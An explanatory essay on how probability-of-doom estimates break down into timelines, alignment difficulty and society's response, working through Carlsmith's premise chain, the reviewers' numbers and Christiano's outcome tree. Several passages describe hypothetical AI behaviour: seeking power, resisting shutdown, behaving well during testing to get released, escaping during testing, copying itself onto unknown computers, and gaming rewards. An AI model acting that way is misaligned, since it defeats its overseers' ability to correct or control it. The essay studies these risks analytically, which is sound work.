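# Breaking down probability-of-doom estimates into timelines, alignment difficulty and society's response

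## What does a probability of doom measure, and what are its three main factors?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other loss from which humanity never recovers. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and on internet forums, and journalists took it up in 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists figures for well-known people that run from 0%, for the investor Marc Andreessen, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. There is no standard method for producing these numbers. Grey and Segerie describe each one as a personal judgement about when AI will advance, how hard it is to align, how well governments will cope and how things could fail. Nobody can check the estimates against past cases, because AI has never caused an existential catastrophe.

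Many people who state a p(doom) have revised it since chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022. To ask why, it helps to distinguish the total from its factors. The total is the overall probability that a person states. A factor is a component that can have its own probability, such as the chance that anyone builds sufficiently powerful AI.

### Which catastrophe?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of existential catastrophe. Extinction means every human has died. In an irreversible collapse, some people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment means humanity no longer has any real influence over where civilization goes and has no realistic way to regain it. Disempowered people might still live in good health and material comfort.

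Another common meaning of doom is AI takeover, in which AI systems end up running the world in place of humans. A takeover might or might not kill everyone. A permanently bad future is a broader category that also includes cases without a takeover, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove. Extinction is one kind of permanently bad future, so a consistent person gives such a future at least as high a probability as extinction, and often a much higher one.

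People can easily misread each other's estimates when they mean different things by "doom". The comments on *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) include an invented conversation in which Alice puts her p(doom) at 90%, meaning disempowerment, and Bob puts his at 5%, meaning extinction. Bob also thinks disempowerment is 95% likely, but he considers it acceptable for the sake of progress. They nearly agree about what will happen, yet each comes away thinking the other is wildly wrong.

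The choice of event matters in careful estimates too. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a 2023 essay contest, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the valuable work that people do. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, the entry gives the probability of an existential catastrophe as about 6% from loss of control over an AGI system and about 12% from any AGI-related cause. A reader who saw only one of these figures could not infer the other. Similarly, a reader who saw only the 46% that Grey and Segerie list for Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, could not infer the separate figures he has published for several of these outcomes.

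### By when, and on what condition?

Two people who agree on the event may still have different periods in mind. King points out that p(doom) can mean the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after AGI arrives, or shortly after superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives. The last two are conditional on AGI or superintelligence arriving rather than tied to a deadline, so comparing them with the first two requires conditional probability.

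A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. Picture 100 equally likely ways the world might go from here. In 50 of them someone builds powerful AI by 2050, and in 10 of those 50 the AI causes an existential catastrophe by the same date. The probability of catastrophe conditional on powerful AI is then 10 out of 50, or 20%. The unconditional probability also counts the 50 worlds with no powerful AI in them, and it comes to 10 out of 100, or 10%. To get from the conditional figure to the unconditional one, multiply the two steps:

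0.5 (powerful AI by 2050) × 0.2 (catastrophe, if it arrives) = 0.1

Someone with these beliefs could honestly answer "20%" or "10%" when asked for a p(doom).

Suppose news persuades this person that powerful AI will arrive by 2050 in 70 of the 100 worlds. Her probability of a catastrophe by 2050 rises to 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%, because AI now arrives before the deadline in more of the worlds. Her conditional estimate stays at 20%, since she has learned nothing about how dangerous the AI will be. An estimate with no deadline may also hardly change. If she was already sure that someone would eventually build powerful AI, she now just expects the same danger sooner.

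Organisations that wanted usable answers have asked for the two parts separately. When Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) announced an essay contest for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, they posed one question about the probability of AGI by January 2043 and another about the probability of catastrophe from loss of control, conditional on AGI by 2070. The Future Fund, a charity funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had published similar estimates in 2022: 20% for AGI by 2043, 60% for AGI by 2100, and 15% for catastrophe if AGI came by 2070. If that 15% held for any arrival date, the fund's numbers would imply a 3% chance that AGI arrives by 2043 and leads to catastrophe, and a 9% chance for arrival by 2100. The fund also said that a figure of 45% for AGI by 2043 would significantly change its thinking. Replacing 20% with 45%, while keeping the 15% unchanged, raises the 3%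 to almost 7%.

Someone who gives a low probability of doom by an early deadline may also be very worried about later decades. A reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who doubt that today's language models will ever become AGI but expect real AGI to be hard to align. They would give a low probability of doom before 2030 and a high one before 2100. An argument with them about the 2030 figure would be an argument about whether language models can become AGI.

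### Timelines, alignment difficulty and response

Most published breakdowns of p(doom) draw on three factors, though they cut them up differently. (The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's well-known report, for example, has six steps.)

Timelines are a person's probabilities for when AI powerful enough to cause the catastrophe will exist. They cover a range of dates, just as a family waiting for a new kitchen might think it has a 10% chance of being ready by June, a 50% chance by September and a near-certain chance by Christmas.

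Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to build powerful AI that won't seek power against its makers' intentions. A shop owner who hires a bookkeeper faces a similar problem on a small scale. She wants someone who won't steal from her, but she has to judge him mostly by how he behaves while she is watching.

Society's response is what developers, governments and others do to prevent, notice, contain or correct failures. A better response makes the same technical flaw less dangerous, just as faulty wiring is less dangerous in a house with smoke alarms and a fire station nearby.

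Experts disagree about all three factors. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 experts how far they agreed with a list of statements, some of which are closely related to these factors. On timelines, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. On alignment, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and on response, 35% agreed that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. More interestingly, respondents who saw future AIs as tools also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. A person who gives up one of these opinions may well give up the others.

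Society's response causes a particular difficulty because people rarely say how much of it they have assumed in their estimates. Some allow for the efforts they expect from governments and companies, while others estimate the risk if everyone carried on as now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, objects to p(doom) partly for this reason. In the thread that *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces, he asks for the probability of doom conditional on action, and proposes that people instead name the smallest policy they think would prevent extinction.

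Basing the estimate on a particular action also causes problems. In the discussion under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one participant suggested asking for the probability of doom if developers built superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. Another replied that developers will have different techniques by then, so the answer could greatly overstate the real risk. This second participant found it most useful to think about the chance of a bad outcome given both a particular state of the alignment problem and a particular strategy for dealing with it. In effect, this approach holds two of the factors fixed, unlike a single overall probability.

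### Why one piece of news can move all three

With the three factors in hand, the calculation from before gains a step. Let A stand for powerful AI arriving by 2050, M for that AI being misaligned (seeking power against its makers' intentions), and F for a failure of the response to stop it before it causes a catastrophe by that date. If a catastrophe requires all three, then

P(catastrophe by 2050) = P(A) × P(M, given A) × P(F, given A and M)

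where the word "given" marks a condition. The rule is valid whether or not the factors influence one another, because each probability already supposes that the earlier steps have happened. Trouble starts when a person revises one factor and leaves the others as they were.

If powerful AI arrives earlier, it can leave less time for alignment research, for legislatures to write rules, and for regulators to hire people who understand them. Grey and Segerie argue that developers also have less time for alignment research and safety testing when they race each other. The invented numbers below start from the 10% in the earlier example and show what happens when a person learns that powerful AI is closer than she thought.

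| | Powerful AI by 2050 | Misaligned, if it arrives | Response fails, if both | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe, if AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| She revises timelines only | 70% | 40% | 50% | 14% | 20% |
| She also allows for the lost time | 70% | 50% | 60% | 21% | 30% |

The second row shows the deadline effect again. In the third row, her total more than doubles and her conditional estimate also rises, even though the news was only about dates. She could fairly attribute the change to timelines or to all three factors.

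A conditional estimate can move in this way even if her risk estimate for each arrival date stays the same, because it is an average over possible dates. Suppose she puts the risk at 30% if powerful AI arrives before 2035, when the world is less prepared, and at 10% if it arrives between 2035 and 2050. If the two periods are equally likely, the average is 20%. If she later gives the early period an 80% chance, the average becomes 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%. Shorter timelines will therefore change her conditional estimate if she thinks preparation time matters, but they need not otherwise.

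Sienicki and Sienicki describe the dependence as a gap between the capabilities of AI and the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt it. The gap widens when capabilities grow faster than that capacity. They caution that neither quantity has an agreed unit, and that a widening gap may still be safe if the safeguards had margin to spare. They add that prevention and recovery may rely on the same institutions and infrastructure, so a single weakness could damage both.

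### ChatGPT and GPT-4

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that learns to produce text from a vast body of writing). On 14 March 2023, the company released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model.

The effect of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on timelines looks simpler than their effect on the other two factors. Grey and Segerie recall that machine-learning experts surveyed in mid-2022 expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay, or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. These systems could do both within months. Anyone who had shared the experts' expectations had good reason to shorten their timelines, which would raise their estimate of the probability of doom by a given date.

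People can cite the same AI systems as evidence that alignment is easy or that it is hard. A language model learns from human writing, takes instructions in ordinary words and seems to grasp much of what people mean by them. This could reassure someone who had feared that a powerful AI would misunderstand every request. But nobody wrote the model's rules by hand, and its inner workings are very hard to read. Someone who worries about how an AI would behave when unsupervised might reply that a fluent and agreeable manner is poor evidence of what it would do with real power.

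Society's response could also improve or worsen. The chatbots drew the attention of the public and politicians to AI, and in May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A US executive order that year required companies that build powerful models to share safety details with the government. However, commercial success also gave those companies more reason to hurry. Grey and Segerie cite the order as an example of how fragile such measures are, since President Trump later rescinded it.

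These effects can cancel. If, by the spring of 2023, the person in the first row of the table had raised her probability of powerful AI by 2050 from 50% to 80%, lowered her probability of misalignment from 40% to 25%, and left the response at 50%, her total would be 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 10%, the same as before.

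## How does Carlsmith's six-premise chain produce a number?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated a probability of about 5% that by 2070 AI systems will seek power against their makers' intentions and permanently disempower humanity. His premise chain multiplies conditional probabilities, like the three-factor calculation above, but has six steps. Open Philanthropy, where he worked, asked a dozen reviewers for their own numbers on the same premises, so readers can see which steps account for the reviewers' very different totals.

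The chain concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capabilities if it beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It does agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it stopped people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, makes plans but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game. An APS system doesn't have to be good at everything, so the definition is easier to meet than that of AGI.

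### The six premises

Carlsmith gives 65% to the timelines premise, which is that building APS systems will become possible and financially feasible by 2070. He spends few pages on it and relies mostly on his own judgement and his colleagues' research. One colleague, Ajeya Cotra, had used the human brain as a benchmark, extrapolated trends in machine learning, and put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070 at more than 65%. In April 2021, the median prediction on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the first publicly known AGI in 2038. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but a figure under 10% struck him as weirdly confident.

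Carlsmith puts 80% on the next premise, incentives, which says that if people can build APS systems, they will have strong reasons to do so. He argues mainly that planning and strategic awareness are useful for many jobs people want done, such as running a company or a series of experiments. Training a planner may also be the cheapest way to automate a job that doesn't strictly need one, or planning may emerge in sophisticated systems whether or not anyone wants it. He uses "incentives" broadly enough to cover these cases, just as people who want tables and can only make flammable ones have an incentive to make flammable tables. The remaining 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems do the work without adding up to a planner. Carlsmith distrusts his own sense that a given task must require planning, because one might have expected driving to require a broad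 understanding of what is going on, and the self-driving cars of 2021 had little of it.

The alignment difficulty premise is that it is much harder to build an APS system that never seeks power in unintended ways after release than to build one that will do so at some point but looks good enough to release. Carlsmith gives this premise a probability of 40%.

His case for difficulty starts from the observation that power helps with almost any objective. A strategically aware AI with slightly wrong objectives would therefore tend to have a reason to gather money and computers and to resist being turned off, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. Getting the objectives exactly right is hard because developers usually train a system on something that only approximates what they want. When researchers rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks in a boat race, it learned to drive in circles,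 hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure of success may leave a system with the wrong objective. An AI trained to leave mazes whose exits all have a green arrow may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. An APS system whose objectives would be served by its release also has a reason to behave well while its developers test it.

Carlsmith gives this premise only 40% partly because it covers only the situations a system will really encounter. He thinks it would be much harder to build one that behaves well in every physically possible situation. Developers can also limit a system's abilities, monitor it, and train hard against any power-seeking they can see. Deception requires the rather specific combination of a system that cares enough about the future to want release and that nobody catches. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and the threat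 of regulation and lawsuits to make doubtful systems less tempting.

The high-impact failures premise is that released APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gives this a 65% probability. To explain why people might release systems they don't trust, he imagines that scientists have bred chimps much cleverer than humans. The chimps would design vaccines and win elections for anyone who gave them enough food and entertainment, but would take power for themselves if they got the chance. During a pandemic, somebody would use them, and those who refused would fall behind. He thinks developers and governments, which vary widely in how careful they are, would feel the same temptation to use APS systems. Against this, he expects smaller failures to provide warnings first, and he notes that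 everyone involved has strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

Carlsmith gives 40% to the disempowerment premise, which is that the damage then grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. He sees a very large gap between damage equal to six hurricanes and the end of human control. A frightening accident could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, just as nuclear accidents helped turn some countries away from nuclear power. But he finds climate change a sobering comparison. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions remained a problem long afterwards. AI systems could also be hard to remove once they had copied themselves onto unknown computers around the world.

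The final premise, catastrophe, is that losing power in this way would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives it 95%. He uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization. Human disempowerment might not meet that definition if the AI systems in charge went on to create something good, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent minds come to want the same worthwhile things. Carlsmith doubts that they do. He writes that an AI programmed to lose at chess wouldn't start to see winning as right as it became more intelligent. He admits that he hasn't thought about this premise very much.

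### From six credences to 5%

The table runs the multiplication on 1,000 imagined worlds, removing at each step those in which the premise turns out false.

| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product | Worlds left of 1,000 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 650 | Timelines |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 520 | Timelines |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | 208 | Alignment difficulty |
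| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% | 135 | Alignment difficulty and response |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 54 | Mainly response |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 51 | None (a value judgement) |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. Conditional on APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, the figure is 51 out of 650, or about 8%.

He regards the 5% as a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen with some of the premises false. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. A system that nobody would have chosen to release might escape during testing. An AI that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. His estimate also excludes other routes to catastrophe, such as people using obedient AI to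 do terrible things.

These omissions are small compared with his uncertainty about the premises. Numbers from the low end of what he found reasonable gave about 1%, and numbers from the high end gave about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. A common objection to such chains is that the number of steps drives the answer, so he also tried a version with three premises. He kept 65% for timelines, gave 35% to alignment difficulty without first assuming strong incentives, and gave 20% to a catastrophe following from those two. The product is 4.6%, close to the original, though he was used to thinking in six steps and took care to keep the versions consistent.

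Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume. By then he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, a revision he first noted in May 2022. When he announced the shorter version, he quoted a passage from its new conclusion that gives no revised numbers for the premises. In it, he calls it "more likely than not" that powerful AI agents will become feasible in his lifetime, and "plausible" that they will be hard to align, that people will deploy them anyway and that efforts at correction will fail. The only number he gives is the overall probability that he will live to see AI systems permanently disempower humanity. Unlike the earlier 5%, this estimate has no fixed year and no separate step for whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. The passage therefore doesn't show which premises lay behind the increase.

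### Which premise belongs to which factor?

The last column of the table needs some defence, because Carlsmith didn't design his premises to fit the three factors.

Incentives belong under timelines because timelines are about when dangerous AI will exist, and a system that is feasible to build doesn't exist until somebody builds it. A person who thinks companies will get by with collections of narrow tools should give a lower probability to dangerous AI by 2070, just as someone who expects slow technical progress should. Carlsmith multiplies his probabilities for the feasibility and incentives premises to get a 52% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 and that people will have strong reasons to build them. New evidence can change one estimate without changing the other much, as when a surprisingly capable chatbot mostly affects the feasibility estimate. Large profits from AI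 agents would affect the incentives estimate.

The alignment difficulty premise mostly matches the factor of the same name, because most of Carlsmith's argument here is about how to give a system the right objectives and check that it has them. The premise also depends partly on society's response, because the law affects how attractive a system of doubtful alignment looks. If a government made companies pay heavily for any harm their AI caused, it could lower the premise's probability without any technical progress.

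The premise about high-impact failures belongs partly under alignment difficulty and partly under society's response. One of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting it is that misaligned systems may have limited abilities or only short-term goals, which concerns how bad the technical flaw is. Another is that people may react well to earlier warnings, which concerns response. In the three-factor calculation, if this premise counts as response, his probability of misalignment is 40% and his probability that the response fails is 0.65 × 0.40 = 26%. If it counts as alignment difficulty, the two figures are swapped. The product is the same either way, but a reader who wanted to know how hard Carlsmith thinks alignment is could conclude either 40% or 26%.

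The disempowerment premise is mainly about society's response, since by that stage misaligned systems are already loose and the question is whether people can stop them. The speed of AI progress also matters, and Carlsmith is more hopeful if capabilities rise gradually, because people then have longer to learn from each failure.

The catastrophe premise doesn't fit any of the three factors. It concerns how bad it would be for humanity to have lost control. Someone could revise this number after reading moral philosophy, without learning anything new about AI. The number also depends partly on a factual question, what goals the AI systems would have, but it isn't an estimate of when they will arrive or whether anyone could have stopped them.

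### What the reviewers thought

Carlsmith collected the reviewers' estimates in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), which is the closest thing to a premise-by-premise baseline from before ChatGPT. Seven of the reviewers span the full range of opinion on whether the chain ends in disaster. Ben Garfinkel studies the governance of AI, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo are forecasters, and Ben Levinstein and David Thorstad are philosophers. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate, later worked at OpenAI.

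| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempower-ment | Catastrophe | Stated total by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
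| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | none given | 95% | 95% for the last three steps together | | | above 77% |

Levinstein's 12% is unsafe to use as a "before" figure in the baseline, because Carlsmith didn't add that review to the collection until July 2023, after GPT-4. Carlsmith first published the collection in December 2021 and added Lifland's review in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT. He added the reviews by superforecasters (forecasters selected for high accuracy on past short-range questions) in October 2023.

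Differences in timelines explain little of the variation in the reviewers' totals. Thorstad has by far the lowest total, yet he thought APS systems were more likely to become feasible by 2070 than Carlsmith did. Lifland gave the same 65% for timelines as Carlsmith, but his total was about six times Carlsmith's. If every reviewer had used 65% for timelines and kept their other answers, multiplying those answers would still give totals from about 0.00002% for Thorstad to 59% for Soares.

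The answers differ most on alignment difficulty, from 0.1% to 95%, and disempowerment, from 0.5% to 95%. These two premises also account for most of the lowness of Thorstad's total. If he had given 40% to each, as Carlsmith did, and kept his other answers, his total would have been 0.7%, about 32,000 times higher. He wanted a more positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that they could disempower humanity permanently. His later paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) argues that mathematical attempts to prove instrumental convergence fail to establish the version that the argument for catastrophe requires.

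Some reviewers reached similar totals from very different beliefs. Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's totals differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, but Garfinkel gave alignment difficulty just 15% because he thought it might be easy in practice to train AI systems not to seek power. Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 40% for that premise and was more optimistic about later ones. Two reviewers outside the table, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer, differed more sharply, though both gave a total of 2%. Wallace gave timelines 10% and high-impact failures 95%, whereas the engineer gave timelines 90% and high-impact failures 10%. News that powerful AI was close should have alarmed Wallace far more than the engineer, who already expected it.

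### Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, step by step

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepted Carlsmith's numbers for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, and lowered the other three. He put the timelines premise at 25% because he expected systems capable of long-range strategic planning to arrive well after other very capable AI. He thought people would have more experience and better tools for alignment by then.

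He based his 20% for disempowerment on a view of society as many badly aligned companies and nations that keep one another in check. He argued that a rogue AI would face other AI systems defending computer networks, and that a government could intercept shipments of computer chips or fire missiles at data centres. He also thought society more prone to excessive caution than to recklessness, and cited the suspension of the Johnson & Johnson Covid vaccine over very rare side effects. Carlsmith replied in the margins of the review that competition among AI systems doesn't help people who can no longer compete with any of them, just as competition among humans doesn't help chimpanzees. He added that if nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will be building a misaligned one.

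Aschenbrenner puts catastrophe at 50% partly because he thinks people would fight hard against an obviously terrible AI, so any AI that did take over would probably be only slightly misaligned. His example is an AI that maximizes GDP and neglects opera. He also thinks an AI might have better values than ours. However, he says that the last steps of the chain don't fit his views well, and that his 20% for disempowerment already counts mostly the catastrophic kind. His total may therefore count some of the same optimism twice.

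Kokotajlo's median date for the arrival of APS systems was 2030. He thought alignment would probably be hard, saw many ways the world might fail to get useful warnings, and doubted that it would respond adequately. The right-hand column shows his number for each premise divided by Aschenbrenner's.

| Premise | Aschenbrenner | His running product | Kokotajlo | His running product | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
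| Timelines | 25% | 25% | 77% | 77% | 3.1 |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% | 90% | 69% | 1.1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 8% | 75% | 52% | 1.9 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 5.2% | 90% | 47% | 1.4 |
| Disempowerment | 20% | 1.0% | 95% | 44% | 4.8 |
| Catastrophe | 50% | 0.5% | 98% | 44% | 2.0 |

Multiplying the ratios shows that Kokotajlo's final product is about 84 times Aschenbrenner's. Their largest difference, nearly fivefold, is on disempowerment, and their second largest is on timelines. Aschenbrenner calculated that using Carlsmith's timelines would raise his total only to about 1.3%. To narrow their disagreement, he and Kokotajlo would have done best to discuss whether people could stop a misaligned AI that had already done a trillion dollars of damage.

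But Kokotajlo stated a total of 65%, while his premises multiply to only 44%, so no premise accounts for the other 21 percentage points. Open Philanthropy didn't require the total to come from the premises, and Kokotajlo was among the reviewers who worried that a chain with many steps pushes estimates down, which may explain the gap. Lifland's premises do multiply to his stated 30%, but he put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by any route at 35–40%, so the chain leaves out five to ten percentage points of that risk.

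Soares, the most pessimistic of the reviewers, used three probabilities instead of Carlsmith's six. He gave 85% to timelines, 95% to a premise like alignment difficulty, conditional only on timelines, and another 95% to catastrophe following from the deployed systems. The product is 77%. A good part of the first 95% reflects pessimism about society's response rather than the difficulty of alignment, because Soares expected civilization to respond so incompetently that humanity could fail at alignment even if it weren't all that hard.

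## What other forms do published breakdowns take?

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the steps along one route to catastrophe. Christiano, the alignment researcher who gave the 46% estimate, instead adds up the probabilities of several kinds of bad outcome. Other writers list the ways people might survive and count the remaining probability as doom. Two economists have built a model with two routes to doom, each a short chain of steps. The form matters because some of these totals can't reflect certain changes of mind.

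### Christiano's outcome tree

Christiano (2023) published his estimates in *My views on “doom”* after seeing people misinterpret a few he had quoted on a podcast. He defines powerful AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete. He defines an AI takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build ones that share human values or care much about helping humans. He estimates deaths separately because people might survive a takeover.

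| Outcome | Probability | Part in which most humans die within ten years of powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% | |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build does | 7% | |
| *Any AI takeover* | *22%* | *11%* |
| Most humans die without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war | 9% | 9% |
| People ruin the future some other way, for example with a permanent dystopia | 15% | none |
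| **Total** | **46%** | **20%** |

The outcomes don't overlap, so he can add their probabilities. A journalist could fairly quote him at 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the event. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* reports that he told the *Bankless* podcast there was a 10–20% chance of a takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. That fits the 11% in the table, but the headline gives only the top of the range.

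Christiano's 46% covers the ten years after somebody builds powerful AI, whether that happens in 2030 or 2060, and he gives no probability that it happens by any particular date. Like any estimate that is conditional on powerful AI, the 46% would rise with shorter timelines only if an early arrival seemed more dangerous than a late one. Models that weight the risk by arrival date make that assumption.

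Alignment difficulty and society's response both affect the tree, but Christiano's numbers combine them. *My views on "doom"* doesn't separate the chance that AI is misaligned from the chance that nobody stops it, and Christiano told a commenter that the estimates already allow for people doing their best to prevent the risk. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* includes a diagram by Michael Trazzi of how probability might flow from one branch to the next, with a warning that the specific flows are probably guesses.

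Christiano came closest to separating the two in the discussion below his post. He guessed that if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, the chance of one by AI systems that humans build would be about 50%, compared with his actual estimate of 15%. If both numbers are right and effort never causes a takeover, then effort prevents 70% of the takeovers that would otherwise happen, and the response fails in the other 30%. But he doubted that "no effort" was fully coherent. Companies would fix some of the problem just to make a good product, and it isn't clear whether that counts as effort.

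The commenter who prompted this guess preferred to split the probability of doom into two parts. He put the chance of things going badly at 95% or more if society's measures were inadequate, and declined to put a firm number on the chance that they would be. He defined inadequate as insufficient for whatever the risk turned out to be. That definition makes the first probability close to 100% almost automatically, so nearly any change in his total has to count as a change in society's response, even if he has learned something about alignment. He said that all his updates came from the second probability.

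More than half of Christiano's total comes from outcomes other than takeover. A complete solution to alignment would remove the 22 points for takeover and leave the other 24, which might even grow slightly because some of the worlds saved from takeover could still have a terrible war. Someone who shares his views could therefore become much more optimistic about alignment and still have a high p(doom).

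Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied with a rough tree of his own. He set aside 33% for futures that don't fit any of his categories, and gave misuse of AI, such as new weapons, a 10% chance of being existentially bad. Otherwise, he thought people had a 60% chance of solving alignment before AI became able to take over the world, and a 40% chance of being too late. His totals follow if the last two steps share the remaining 67%:

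0.67 × 0.10 = 7% (misuse)

0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 24% (takeover)

0.67 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 36% (fine)

This makes his probability of doom 31%, plus whatever share of the unclassified 33% turns out badly. He thought many humans would live reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers, so he put the chance of everyone dying at 15–20%. His takeover figure is within two points of Christiano's, but he guessed that the similarity mostly reflected "the uninformativeness of explicit credences in this domain". He thought their main difference was that he was more sceptical about existential catastrophes without a takeover, because he thinks derailing the world would take active effort.

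Christiano largely agreed, writing that the numbers added little to his basic view that AI takeover is a real possibility and that a lot will happen in the ten years after powerful AI. He also warned that he might say 33% one day, 50% the next and 66% the day after, usually without new evidence. A difference of that size between his 46% and a later figure may therefore not reflect anything he has learned.

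### Counting the ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start with survival rather than doom. They list four ways humanity could survive AI, and they assume that AI destroys humanity if all four fail. In a technical plateau, the science is too hard for anyone ever to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If alignment succeeds, extremely powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. If oversight succeeds, some AI systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect these systems and turn them off.

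To get a p(doom), they multiply the chances that each of these fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They compare this to flipping up to four biased coins, where one head is enough to save everybody. Three of their invented characters give these probabilities of success:

| Way of surviving | Closest factor | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
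| Technical plateau | Timelines | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | Response | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | Alignment difficulty | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | Response, partly alignment difficulty | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| **Probability of doom** | | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** |

For the alignment fan, the probability of doom is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%. It is 66% for a pessimist who gives each route a 10% chance, and 0.01% for a strong optimist who gives each 90%. Cappelen and his co-authors think their arguments rule out the strong optimist's numbers, but they don't claim to know which of the other columns is right.

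Their model includes each factor, but its timelines factor explains little of the change in estimates since ChatGPT because the model covers the next few thousand years. On that scale, someone whose forecast for powerful AI moves from 2060 to 2030 has no reason to change her estimate of the probability of a technical plateau, unless she previously thought powerful AI might never arrive. They say that the same arguments could apply to shorter periods, in which case arrival dates would matter more.

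The long horizon also makes oversight look much less promising. Cappelen and colleagues argue that most safety measures have some weak point, such as a human supervisor who makes mistakes or an off switch that jams, and that small risks add up. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously in any given year, it would have a 97% chance of lasting 30 years but only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000. Two people could therefore agree about how good oversight is and still give it very different scores because they were considering different periods.

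An improvement in one factor can make another worse. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody bans further research, as they might have if the city had been destroyed, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the device and destroys humanity. Suppose the alignment fan hears about a device like this. She raises her estimate for oversight from 40% to 45%, but lowers her estimate for a cultural plateau from 20% to 10% because she now expects fewer frightening accidents. Her p(doom) rises from 21.6% to 22.3%, even though she learned only that safety technology had improved.

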